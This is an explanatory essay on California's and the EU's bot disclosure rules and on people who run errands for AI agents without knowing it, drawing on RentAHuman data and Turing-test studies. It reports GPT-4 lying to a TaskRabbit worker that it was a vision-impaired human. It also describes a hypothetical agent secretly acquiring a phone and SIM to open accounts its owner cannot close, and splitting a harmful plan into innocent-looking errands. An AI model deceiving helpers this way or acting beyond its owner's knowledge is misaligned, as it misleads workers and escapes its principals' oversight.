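# Bot disclosure laws and whether people know when an AI is giving them instructions

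## What are bot disclosure laws, and why would someone helping an AI need them?

A bot disclosure law requires whoever runs or builds an automated system to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, which is called identity disclosure. A bot here is an automated account or program that communicates with people, for example by posting on social media, answering customers in a chat window or sending private messages. The two most relevant laws are a California statute, which passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and whose disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. California's statute covers only bots that someone uses deceptively to promote a sale or influence a vote, while the European rule covers most AI systems that converse with people.

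Since AI systems began hiring people for errands, some have also discussed using bot disclosure laws to protect anyone who does a job for an AI without realising it, though the laws weren't designed for that.

### What the lawmakers wanted

California's push for a bot disclosure law came out of the 2016 US presidential election. Eaves (2018), in *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, reported that social media bots had produced some 3.8 million tweets about the election, 19 percent of the total. Twitter had also told a US Senate committee that a Russian intelligence agency held 2,752 accounts on the service, 47 percent of them bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1001* (2018), also described a commercial use of bots. A company called Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times over as "followers" to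 more than 200,000 customers. At least 55,000 of the accounts copied the names, pictures and home towns of real users.

Robert Hertzberg, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Eaves that "it's all about fraud". His examples were a company that inflates its follower count before selling shares, firms that charge for fake followers, and bots that inflame both sides of the gun debate after a school shooting. He wanted people to know when a message came from a computer, without controlling what anyone said. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that the original bill covered all bots, including those used for parody and art, and worked with Hertzberg's office to narrow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), the final text, limits the disclosure duty to sales and votes.

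The European Union also requires disclosure, through a general law on AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding guide to Article 50 of that law, list the risks that the duties should reduce: impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, and harm to democratic processes and to trust in society. Disclosure also helps people who talk directly to an AI decide how far to rely on its answers.

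Trust has also become a higher priority in California. In *AB 410*, its analysis of a 2025 bill to widen the statute, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the main concern in 2018 was commercial and political deception, and that generative AI had since raised the prospect of manipulation in many other settings. The bill's author, Assemblymember Wilson, argued more broadly that Californians have a right to know who or what they are interacting with online.

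All of these aims concern people whom a machine might mislead into buying, voting, investing or believing something, not people who do work for the machine. The closest exception is a passage in which the European Commission asks that AI agents disclose the person they act for, so that people can see who delegated the authority and who is responsible for the consequences. Its examples are bookings, purchases, correspondence and contracts. An errand would fit among them, but the Commission does not seem to have had errands in mind, let alone harmful ones. Disclosure could still help an unwitting worker, but any such help would be a side effect.

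### Why an AI system would ask a person for help

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps with tools such as email, payments or a web browser, and with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals, and the less anyone has to specify how. For example, a chatbot can tell a traveller which train to catch from Paris to London, while an agent can also book the ticket.

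An AI agent has no body, so it cannot lift a parcel or sign at a counter. It also cannot hold a driving licence, and some online services will refuse it an account because they require a phone number or an identity document. The obvious way around these obstacles is to ask a person. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) points out that an agent needs only a user's card details or login to a labour platform such as Fiverr or Upwork to message workers, fill in the forms and pay. The agent can then use whatever abilities a worker has, including the sense of smell. Krook imagines an agent asking a worker whether some food smells bad before the delivery goes ahead.

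In February 2026 a marketplace called RentAHuman opened where AI agents can hire people, posting jobs directly through a software interface. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the postings there and concluded in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that protecting the workers requires, among other things, a mandatory label showing the type of client.

The reasoning behind such a label is that when an AI system needs a person for some step, it depends on that person's agreement. Someone who knows that an AI is asking might refuse, ask what the job is for, or report it to the platform or the police, and they have less reason to do any of this if they think the client is human. This argument rests on a guess about behaviour that could be wrong, since a courier who needs the money may not care whether the client is a human or an AI.

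Most errands that agents arrange will presumably be harmless, but some could result from misuse or misaligned AI. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, such as a thief who has an agent hire couriers to move stolen goods. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend, such as an agent that quietly gathers money or equipment for a purpose no human gave it.

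*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where it is the AI itself. The paper adds that the two can mix, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. The distinction matters for disclosure because it determines who would have to be honest. A criminal user wants to hide the AI's role from the helper and may try to suppress any notice. If the AI is misaligned, there may be no human who knows that the helper exists.

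### The courier

Suppose the owner of a small firm that imports ceramic tiles subscribes to an AI agent from a software company. She connects it to the firm's email, a payment card and an account on a gig platform, where people take on short paid jobs. She is both the agent's operator, the person who runs it, and its principal, the person it acts for. These can be different people, as when an agency runs an agent for a client. The gig account shows the name "Sam" and no photograph.

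One afternoon the agent picks a courier from the platform's list and sends him this message: "Hi, could you collect a small parcel for me today? It's at the front desk of the storage place on Mill Road, under the name Harper. It needs to be at reception, 48 Quay Street, before 5. I'll pay $35, plus $10 if you send me a photo when it's there. Thanks! Sam."

The courier asks whether he will need identification. Within seconds he gets a reply that the name is enough. He collects a box about the size of a shoebox, leaves it at Quay Street, sends the photograph and receives $45. He has met nobody except two receptionists.

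The courier thinks Sam is human and, if asked, would probably guess that Sam works at one of the two addresses and was too busy to go. The first name, the "for me" and the thank-you are enough to make him think so. The message never states that a human wrote it, so it contains no outright lie, except perhaps the name. The same thing could happen in Sacramento or Rotterdam, but under different laws.

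The story so far leaves open why the parcel has to move, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **The ordinary version.** The box holds tile samples. The owner told the agent to get them to an architect by five o'clock.
- **The misuse version.** The tile firm is a front. The owner set the agent to move phones that she bought with stolen card details, through a string of couriers who each know only their own two addresses.
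- **The misaligned version.** The owner asked only for help with invoices. The box holds a phone and a SIM card, which the agent ordered so that it could open online accounts that she does not know about and cannot close. She has no idea that there is a parcel.

The courier sees the same message and earns the same money in every version. Similar things have happened. Mehta and Deshkumar found a job on RentAHuman from an account called "Clawdia", which had connected through the site's channel for AI agents. The job was to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a human was behind the account.

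### What the courier does not know

An unwitting helper is someone who carries out a task for an AI system without knowing that an AI assigned it, or without knowing what the task is for. The courier does not know that he is talking to an AI, whom it is acting for, or what the delivery is for. A rule requiring the AI to disclose that it is an AI may still leave him not knowing whom it is acting for or the purpose of the delivery.

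Identity disclosure tells people who or what is speaking to them. A line at the top, "This message comes from an AI agent", would correct the courier's mistake about Sam if it were included and he read it. The mistake is a natural one, and asking does not always clear it up. In a 2023 test of OpenAI's model GPT-4, a worker asked whether the client was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it was a human with poor eyesight, as Vice reported in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*.

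Sometimes a disclosure will also reveal the principal. The European Commission asks for this from agents, so a message in Rotterdam might add that Sam acts for the tile firm. California's statute, where it applies, requires only disclosure that the sender is a bot. How useful the firm's name is depends on the purpose of the errand. In the ordinary version, it tells the courier all he could want to know about his client. In the misuse version, it is the name of a front, which means little to him but might give the police a lead. In the misaligned version, the name is accurate because the agent does run on the firm's account, but it is misleading because nobody at the firm wants the parcel moved. A courier who called the firm to check would find this out at once, and so would the owner. For catching a misaligned agent, the principal's name may well be more useful than knowing that Sam is an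 AI.

Krook quotes a RentAHuman posting, probably for the same Barcelona delivery, that discloses both facts. It begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today" and requests a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House at 19:30. Readers can tell that the request comes from an AI, or someone pretending to be one, and they know at least the first name of the principal, David. The posting doesn't explain why he wants the delivery.

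The European Commission wants an identity notice to convey that the other party is an AI, not a human. Such a notice doesn't cover the purpose of the task, so an honest notice could have exactly the same wording in the ordinary version and the misaligned one.

Even knowing exactly who the other party is would not be enough to keep someone from unknowingly helping with a crime. Krook recalls an old English case, *Saunders & Archer*, in which a husband poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. She knew who had given her the apple but not that it was poisoned. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not her. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent.

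Splitting a job into pieces makes it easy to keep workers ignorant in this way. Krook imagines an agent that, on a terrorist's instructions, hires people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal and looks innocent. All five workers could know that their client is an AI, and whose AI it is, without any of them learning the errands' combined purpose.

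Couriers rarely know what is in the box, even when the client is human, which limits what anyone can reasonably expect of a disclosure law. But a courier with a human client can usually assume that somebody knows what the parcel is for and would have to answer for it. If an AI agent is the go-between, that assumption may be false. Krook argues that if a misaligned agent organises a crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible under criminal law, because the user did not intend it, the developer did not foresee it and the worker may not have known. A notice that Sam is an AI would warn the courier not to assume that a human is responsible. It would not tell him what is in the box, and if he asked Sam, the answer would come from the agent.

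## Have people worked for an AI without knowing it, and could they have told?

At least one person has worked for an AI without knowing it. In 2023 a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, spent about an hour doing things for OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked only near the end whether the client was a robot. But researchers had set up that job as a test. Most of the well-known cases since then are weaker evidence, because they were publicity stunts, everyone involved knew about the AI, or nobody has established who wrote the job posting. There are probably more cases than the public record shows, since a worker who never finds out has nothing to report, but nobody knows how many more.

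### The TaskRabbit test

ARC Evals, a nonprofit research group, tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. OpenAI included part of the TaskRabbit exchange in the system card, the safety document published with the model, and the excerpt became famous. The longer log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that humans supplied most of the plan. In the popular version, GPT-4 gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and decides to trick a human into solving it. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) presented it more or less that way.

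The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account required solving a CAPTCHA, so they instructed GPT-4 to hire a human who would open the account and send back the login details. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and typed back what was on the screen.

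GPT-4 did the rest of the hiring without much help. It wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered a question about which email address to use. The worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that idea with the reasoning that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

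After this hint, GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot and got back the numbers of the squares to click. The site then showed a second puzzle. The worker, 57 minutes after saying hello, asked whether the client was a robot, adding a laughing reaction. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and make up an excuse instead, and it replied with the story about poor eyesight. The worker solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip, then went back to the login page, where the puzzle had expired. The researchers stopped there because they did not want to trouble the worker again.

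GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself. Nothing in the published log tells it to deny being an AI, although the fake name nudged it in that direction and ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts. But GPT-4 did not decide to involve a human, either at the start or when it got stuck, so the test is weaker evidence of what AI agents will do unprompted than its reputation suggests. The test is also old, and its slow manual steps are no longer an obstacle because an agent in 2026 can use a browser without a researcher clicking for it.

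The worker knew the client as Mary and eventually became suspicious because the job was to solve puzzles designed to stop robots. A job like collecting a parcel would offer no such hint. The suspicion did not change what the worker did. The worker may have believed the excuse, not cared, or not wanted to argue with a paying client, having asked for a good review less than twenty minutes earlier. With only one worker and no interview afterwards, it's impossible to say which explanation is right.

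### Shops, forums and inboxes

Since then, companies have let AI systems run small businesses that depend on people, though not always in secret. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, answered customers and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves. Because their firm had set up the experiment, the staff knew that an AI was giving them instructions, even when Claude promised to deliver goods in person.

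A better example of people finding out afterwards comes from a debating forum, not a workplace. Starting in late 2024, University of Zurich researchers spent about four months using accounts to post AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised the concern that an AI had written the comments.

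That is a large group of attentive, argumentative readers, and they had months to notice. Some may have suspected an AI without saying so. A researcher also reviewed the comments before they were posted, so the AI was not acting alone, and nobody ran an errand for it. Still, in one respect the case is closer to the courier's than a laboratory test is, because the readers had no particular reason to suspect a machine.

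Agents also write to strangers about paid work. *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam* (Heute, April 2026), an Austrian newspaper report, described thousands of autonomous agents clogging social media inboxes with offers of paid services. These agents were looking for clients rather than workers. Users were annoyed, so at least some of them had worked out that the senders were AI agents.

### RentAHuman, where the client may be an agent

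On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, workers know from the start that the client might be an AI, because that is the site's selling point. This should make it a useful contrast with the courier's platform. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, explains that a developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. The agent can then message someone directly or post a job that people apply for. The worker sends proof, usually a photograph, and the site releases the payment it has been holding. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, lists jobs such as checking that a shop's address exists, holding up a street sign for a photo, filming an ordinary hour of one's life, and finding a thirsty-looking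 tree and watering it.

A worker who knows that the client may be an agent still doesn't know whether it is one. heise online's *Rent a human* reported that both humans and agents write job requests on the site. The best figures come from Mehta and Deshkumar, who downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings on 20 February 2026. Software had submitted 99 of them (32.7 percent) through what they call programmatic channels, which don't require anyone to fill in the web form. The other 204 came through the website.

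The 99 are not a count of AI clients, because a person can write a simple script that posts jobs, or may be supervising an agent that does. An agent that operates a web browser would look like a human visitor and fall among the 204, so Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound. That is right for automation, but the share of AI clients could be lower.

They found other signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 jobs under three names, including "Claude", typically 28 seconds apart. That is faster than people type job postings, so it is good evidence that software submitted them. Either a human or an AI could have decided what to ask for.

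Workers on the site could see even less than the two researchers. The one label that might have told them who was hiring was the client-type field in the site's records. It read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that software had submitted, even though the marketplace was built for AI clients. Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to label clients accurately and to show which channel each job came through.

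They also wanted to know how many of the jobs looked harmful. Each of them read all the postings separately and marked the ones that raised a security concern. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement that chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They then sorted the worrying postings into six classes:

- fraud involving accounts and login details
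- impersonating someone else, for example in a job interview
- gathering or checking information about places and people
- manipulating social media
- getting around login security
- abusing referral bonuses

The six classes of abuse are more reliable than the totals, since one table lists 35 postings in those classes and another lists 51 abusive postings. The abusive share of postings is therefore roughly 12 to 17 percent. These were not mostly schemes by AI agents. The requests for someone to sit job interviews under another person's profile and for batches of new email accounts both came through the web form, so a human probably typed them. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of malicious people using the site, only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their owners wanted, and no evidence of outsiders hijacking an agent to post jobs.

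Two of their examples concern who knows that an AI is involved. In the first, an account with the name of an AI coding tool posted seven programming and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such a tool could hire people without the knowledge of the developer using it. If so, the developer knows no more than the tile importer does in the version of the courier's story where the AI is misaligned.

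In the second example, an automated system posted seven jobs that asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answers to a web address that fed them back into the software. The workers might have guessed that the client was a program, but the librarian who answered heard an ordinary human voice and had no reason to suspect they were helping an automated system. A label on the job posting would not have informed the librarian. Opening hours are harmless, but the same arrangement would work for asking when a particular employee is on duty.

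### How much of it was real

It's unclear how many people have done any work through RentAHuman. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by Eva Wolfangel, a journalist at the German newspaper Die Zeit. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends the article with an advertisement for them, so it is not an ideal source. According to the article, a researcher, Christopher Helm, found that anyone could open the site's database without a password. He downloaded it in February, and every profile listed zero total bookings. He then contacted hundreds of users, some of whom had paid $10 a month to be more visible to agents, and none had ever received a job.

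But Patricia Tani, one of the site's founders, told the press that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, as Becher reported in March. The two claims may be partly compatible, because workers can either be booked directly or apply for posted jobs, and a column for bookings might count only the direct ones. Helm's download was also some weeks older. But Mehta and Deshkumar's data favour the sceptics. Of the 37 postings that the site marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. Their table shows that 0.8 percent of available places had been filled, and they give a higher figure elsewhere in the paper, though still only a few percent.

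The gap may exist partly because clients got work without paying for it. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A record of completed jobs would not include tasks done this way for an unknown client.

The number of workers is just as doubtful. The site claimed 539,000 within two weeks of opening and more than 776,000 by July 2026, when JURIST published its commentary. RentAHuman's home page has also advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Helm found that more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles he downloaded were duplicates, and that two-thirds of the rest listed no skills or other details. A security lapse in March exposed 187,714 email addresses, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*, when the site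 was advertising nearly 600,000 workers. If the leak covered everyone, about a third of the advertised workers had an address of their own.

Even the number of jobs is probably misleading, because it seems to count each place in a posting as a separate job. In March the press reported about 11,300 open jobs, or one for every fifty workers. A few weeks earlier, the home page had listed 12,049, and Mehta and Deshkumar got exactly that number by adding up the places in their 303 postings. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account would have counted as 500 jobs.

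Some of the work that did take place was advertising. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $20 an hour, then $5, and heard nothing. Rogers then applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110 and got the job almost at once. It turned out to be a promotion for an AI start-up, as did his next job, putting up flyers. After he lost interest in the flowers, the agent sent him ten messages in about a day, as often as every half hour, and then contacted him at his work email.

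At least one of RentAHuman's most famous stories supports Wilkins's general complaint in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* A bot called Memeothy had supposedly hired several people. Three of them told Wolfangel that they had contacted the bot, not the other way round, and had arranged everything in private messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week and suggested moving to X because of technical problems. Artificial Studio concluded that a human was probably involved.

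The courier thinks a human is hiring him when it's an AI, while some people on RentAHuman seem to have thought an AI was hiring them when it was a human. In both cases, the worker went by what the client appeared to be and had no way to check.

The site may have become more substantial since the spring. *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, mentions paid work such as recording household chores to train robots, and an experiment with a laundromat that an AI manages. These are the company's own claims, and the profile gives no figures. RentAHuman's home page now appeals to human customers at least as much as to AI agents, which makes it even less certain whether a client is a person or an AI.

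### Telling an AI from a human

Controlled tests measure how well people can spot an AI, which these cases do not. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a version of the Turing test, published as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge, either a student or a paid online participant, exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was which. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

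The result depended heavily on the model's instructions. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of a particular kind of young person, judges chose it rather than the real person as the human 73 percent of the time, well above chance. Without the persona, they chose it only 36 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56 percent with the persona, which was statistically no different from chance. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 percent.

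So whether people can detect an AI depends partly on whether somebody wants them to. An agent that writes in its default style is easier to recognise than one told to sound like Sam. An operator who wants to mislead couriers can write that instruction in a minute, and an honest operator might write it too, to make the messages friendlier.

AI voices are not much easier to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people short recordings of real speakers and of AI copies of their voices. Listeners took the copy to be the same person as the original about 80 percent of the time, and identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced the systems used in both studies with better ones, so detection rates today could well be lower.

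The courier is probably less likely to recognize an AI than the judges in the Turing test were. The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, could compare it with the human, and could ask anything they liked for five minutes. The courier has one message about a parcel and is not looking for a machine.

A message that assigns a short task also contains little that could reveal whether its author is an AI. In an open conversation, the other party has to produce opinions, jokes, memories and reactions to odd questions, and any of these may seem wrong to the judge. Sam's message gives two addresses, a name, a deadline and a price. Almost any client, human or AI, would write something similar, because the task determines most of the content. The rest, such as a greeting and a thank-you, is too common to count as evidence. Many human clients also have an AI tool write their messages,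 so even a phrase that sounds artificial would not prove that the client is an AI.

A courier could ask more questions, but each one takes unpaid time, and the client may give the job to somebody else or leave a poor review. If he asks outright whether the client is an AI, he could be lied to, as the TaskRabbit worker was.

The better clues are not in the wording of the messages. Sam answers within seconds, at any hour, and never phones. A regular courier might notice that over weeks, as Rogers noticed the half-hourly reminders. But someone running a one-afternoon errand has little time to notice, and an agent can wait a few minutes before it replies. The purpose of the job made the TaskRabbit worker suspicious, but workers can't tell the purpose once an agent has split a plan into small errands. In an example from JURIST, one worker notes when a person leaves a building each morning and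 another notes which car is parked at a certain address at night.

Even if the courier were fairly good at spotting AI clients, it would not help him much while they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty clients on his platform is an agent, and that he judges correctly 70 percent of the time whether a client is human. Out of 1,000 clients, 50 are agents, and he spots 35 of them. He also wrongly suspects 285 of the 950 humans. When he suspects an agent, he is right about one time in nine, and if he turned down everyone he suspected, he would lose eight human clients for every agent he avoided. A courier who needs the money would soon stop guessing. The EU's disclosure duty does not apply when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but that is far from obvious from a message like Sam's.

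## What does California's bot law require, and does it cover an AI that assigns tasks?

California's bot law probably does not require the tile importer to tell the courier that Sam is an AI. The statute bans one narrow kind of deception and does not impose a general duty to disclose. The ban's literal wording may cover hiring a courier, but a case against the importer would probably fail because Sam's message is almost entirely true. If Sam hides that it is an AI without the importer's knowledge, the law almost certainly does not apply.

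The statute consists of four short sections of the state's Business and Professions Code, 17940 to 17943, and has applied since 1 July 2019. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a person may not use a bot to communicate online with another person in California when all of the following are true:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other about its artificial identity.
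- The purpose of misleading them is to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication.
- The purpose of that deception is to get someone to buy or sell goods or services commercially, or to sway how people vote.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies only when someone hides the bot in order to deceive people about something else, and that deception is meant to influence a sale or a vote. Someone who hides a bot as a joke, or to avoid an awkward conversation, does not break this law.

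### Whether Sam is a bot

Sam's account fits the definition fairly well. The statute defines a bot as an "automated online account" for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". The importer connected the agent to the account, but the agent picks the courier, writes the messages and releases the payment. If giving the agent its job made all of this the result of a person, there would be hardly any bots, since somebody sets up every one of them. EFF, commenting on the signed bill, read the definition as excluding scheduled tweets and vacation responders. A human writes those in advance and software only sends them, whereas Sam's agent composes its own messages.

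Shared accounts are harder to classify. If the importer often writes to couriers herself, the agent may no longer produce "substantially all" of the activity, and the account would no longer legally be a bot. An operator could deliberately avoid the law by typing a share of the messages by hand.

The law also covers only online messages, meaning those on a public-facing website or application. A gig app that anyone can download should qualify, even though only the courier sees the message. A phone call probably would not. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) begins with Google's Duplex, a 2018 system that phones restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings and imitates human pauses and "ums". The receptionist who takes the booking is unlikely to know that a machine is calling, and California's bot law probably gives him no right to be told.

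### The 10 million visitors

The ban has no size threshold, although some summaries and EFF's commentary say the law applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. Section 17940 uses that figure to define "online platform", but the ban uses only the word "online". The term "online platform" appears in only one other place, a sentence in section 17942 that exempts "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts and internet service providers, from any duty.

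The mistake probably comes from the bill's history. Until August 2018 the draft defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform". On 24 August the Legislature amended the bill to add the 10 million threshold to the definition of a platform and remove the platform from the definition of a bot. The summaries would be right under the older definition, but under the current one a courier on a small local gig app has the same protection as a Facebook user.

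The exemption also affects the courier by freeing the gig platform from any duty to find out whether Sam is a bot or to label the account.

### Selling, deceiving and intending to

The statute covers "a purchase or sale of goods or services" and does not specify which side the bot is on, though Hertzberg had bots that sell things in mind. The courier sells a delivery, the tile firm buys it, and Sam's $35 is the incentive. Under a literal reading of the statute, Sam's message satisfies this condition.

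A court might read the bot law more narrowly. The Legislature put it in the same part of the code as the False Advertising Law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2018 summary describes that law as covering misleading statements by people who want to dispose of property or perform services. It protects buyers from sellers, and a court could conclude that the bot law protects the same people. But the False Advertising Law expressly applies to deception by sellers, and the bot law has no such wording, so the literal reading looks slightly better. Even then, the bot law would cover only paid work by independent workers. An employee's wages are not obviously the price of a service in a commercial transaction, and the receptionist who hands over the box sells nothing to Sam.

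The condition about content is a bigger obstacle. In the ordinary version, everything Sam's message says about the job is true, including the addresses, the deadline and the pay. A prosecutor could reply that "for me" and the signature are also content, and that they suggest a human client. But then misleading someone about the bot's identity would also count as deceiving them about the content, and the Legislature listed the two separately. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

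In the misuse version, the importer hides an important fact, that the phones in the box are stolen, so a prosecutor would have a stronger case. But the message makes no claim about what is in the box, so it's debatable whether the omission deceives the courier about the content of the communication or only about the content of the parcel.

An invented explanation is a clearer case. GPT-4 told the TaskRabbit worker that it was a human with poor eyesight, and this false reason for the request is hard to describe as anything other than content. But it would be difficult to find a person who intended the lie.

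Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri*, a law firm's commentary on the new statute, predicted that the words about intent and knowledge would make violations harder to prove. An earlier draft would have made them much easier to prove by presuming an intent to mislead whenever somebody used a bot without disclosing it, a clause Hertzberg agreed to in April 2018. The final text has no such presumption, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the importer was thinking when she let the agent work under the name "Sam". An email might show that she picked the name so that couriers would take the agent for one of her staff, but there may be no such evidence if the software came with the name already filled in.

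In the misaligned version, no one has violated this law, even though Sam has misled the courier. The statute applies to a "person", which can be a human, a company, a trust, a government or another legal entity, but not an AI system, so the agent itself cannot break it. The importer is a person and uses a bot, but she does not intend to mislead a courier she has never heard of. The software company may have sold her an agent that is prone to hide what it is, but the company is not using that agent to talk to the courier, and selling a badly made product is different from intending to deceive. If the importer discovered what the agent was doing and let it continue, one could argue that she intended the deception.

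The Legislature has since begun to consider AI agents that act on their own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) analyses a bill that would clarify that "person" does not include AI systems or autonomous agents in the state's public records and public meetings laws. Both houses passed a version of the bill in August 2026. The bill concerns who may take part in government and does not change the bot law.

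An operator can avoid the risk by disclosing the bot. The notice has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. The April 2018 draft specified type size, contrasting colours and when the notice had to come in a recording, while the final text leaves such details to judgment. The words "AI agent" in the first line of Sam's message would surely be enough, but a label on a profile page that couriers seldom open might not be.

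Disclosure protects the operator from liability under the bot law even if the rest of the message is false. A thief who discloses that her agent is a bot but lies about the parcel does not violate the bot law, though the laws against fraud and handling stolen goods still apply.

### The free speech objection

The law is this narrow largely because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A disclosure rule compels speech by requiring someone to add a sentence they would rather leave out.

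In a letter opposing Hertzberg's original, broader bill, EFF (2018) argued that bots often carry human speech. Its examples included an account that posts poetry and one that makes fun of people who can't resist arguing, even with a bot, and a label can spoil that kind of work.

EFF also objected to requiring large platforms to investigate any reported account within 72 hours and decide whether to label or remove it. Platforms would have to guess from signs such as mouse movements and typing rhythm, so they could easily mistake a disabled person who dictates their posts for a bot.

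Courts allow the government to regulate the time, place or manner of speech if the rule applies regardless of content, is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leaves the speaker other good ways to communicate. EFF thought the bill failed the last two parts of this test. It argued that concern about manipulated voters does not justify making artists reveal whether a person or a program made a piece, and that an artist whose work depends on the audience not knowing has no other way to make it.

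Lamo and Calo reached a similar view and mainly advised regulating bots one context at a time. They argued that no single public interest justifies labelling every bot, so a general law would need a separate justification for each setting it covered. They suggested starting with commercial bots, because courts give commercial speech less protection and the government already requires paid celebrities to disclose their sponsors.

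They acknowledged that this approach has a legal drawback. A law that singles out sales and elections is no longer content-neutral, so the state has to defend it under the rules for compelled speech. They also doubted that labels would do much about political bots, since large numbers of labelled accounts can still make a politician look popular or drown out a discussion.

Their other worry was anonymity. Suppose a politician suspects an account that keeps criticising him is an unlabelled bot, and he complains to a prosecutor. The only way to check is to find whoever is behind the account. A human critic would then have to give up their anonymity to prove they are human, although they did nothing wrong.

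These are good reasons not to label every bot, but they are weak arguments against requiring disclosure in job offers. Lamo and Calo quote the Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, and Sam's message does little else. The courier's uncertainty about whether Sam is human serves no artistic purpose. Anonymity also matters less, because a gig platform normally has the client's payment details and could confirm that a client is human without telling the courier the client's name. Free speech therefore explains why California did not cover all bots, but not why the statute fits hiring so badly. The more likely explanation is that in 2018 nobody had brought legislators the problem of an AI that hires people.

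A later law review comment, *I Smell a Bot*, recommends expanding the commercial part of the statute so that the law no longer appears to target political speech. Such an expansion could include hiring.

EFF raised the First Amendment again in 2025 to oppose Wilson's bill, which would extend disclosure to bots in general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two main replies. The first was that an AI has no free speech rights of its own. The committee quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who points out that toasters and mobile phones have none either. It also cited a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes choices that no human made. The programmers of an old customer-service bot wrote every answer, so the answers were arguably their speech, but nobody writes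 a language model's answers in advance.

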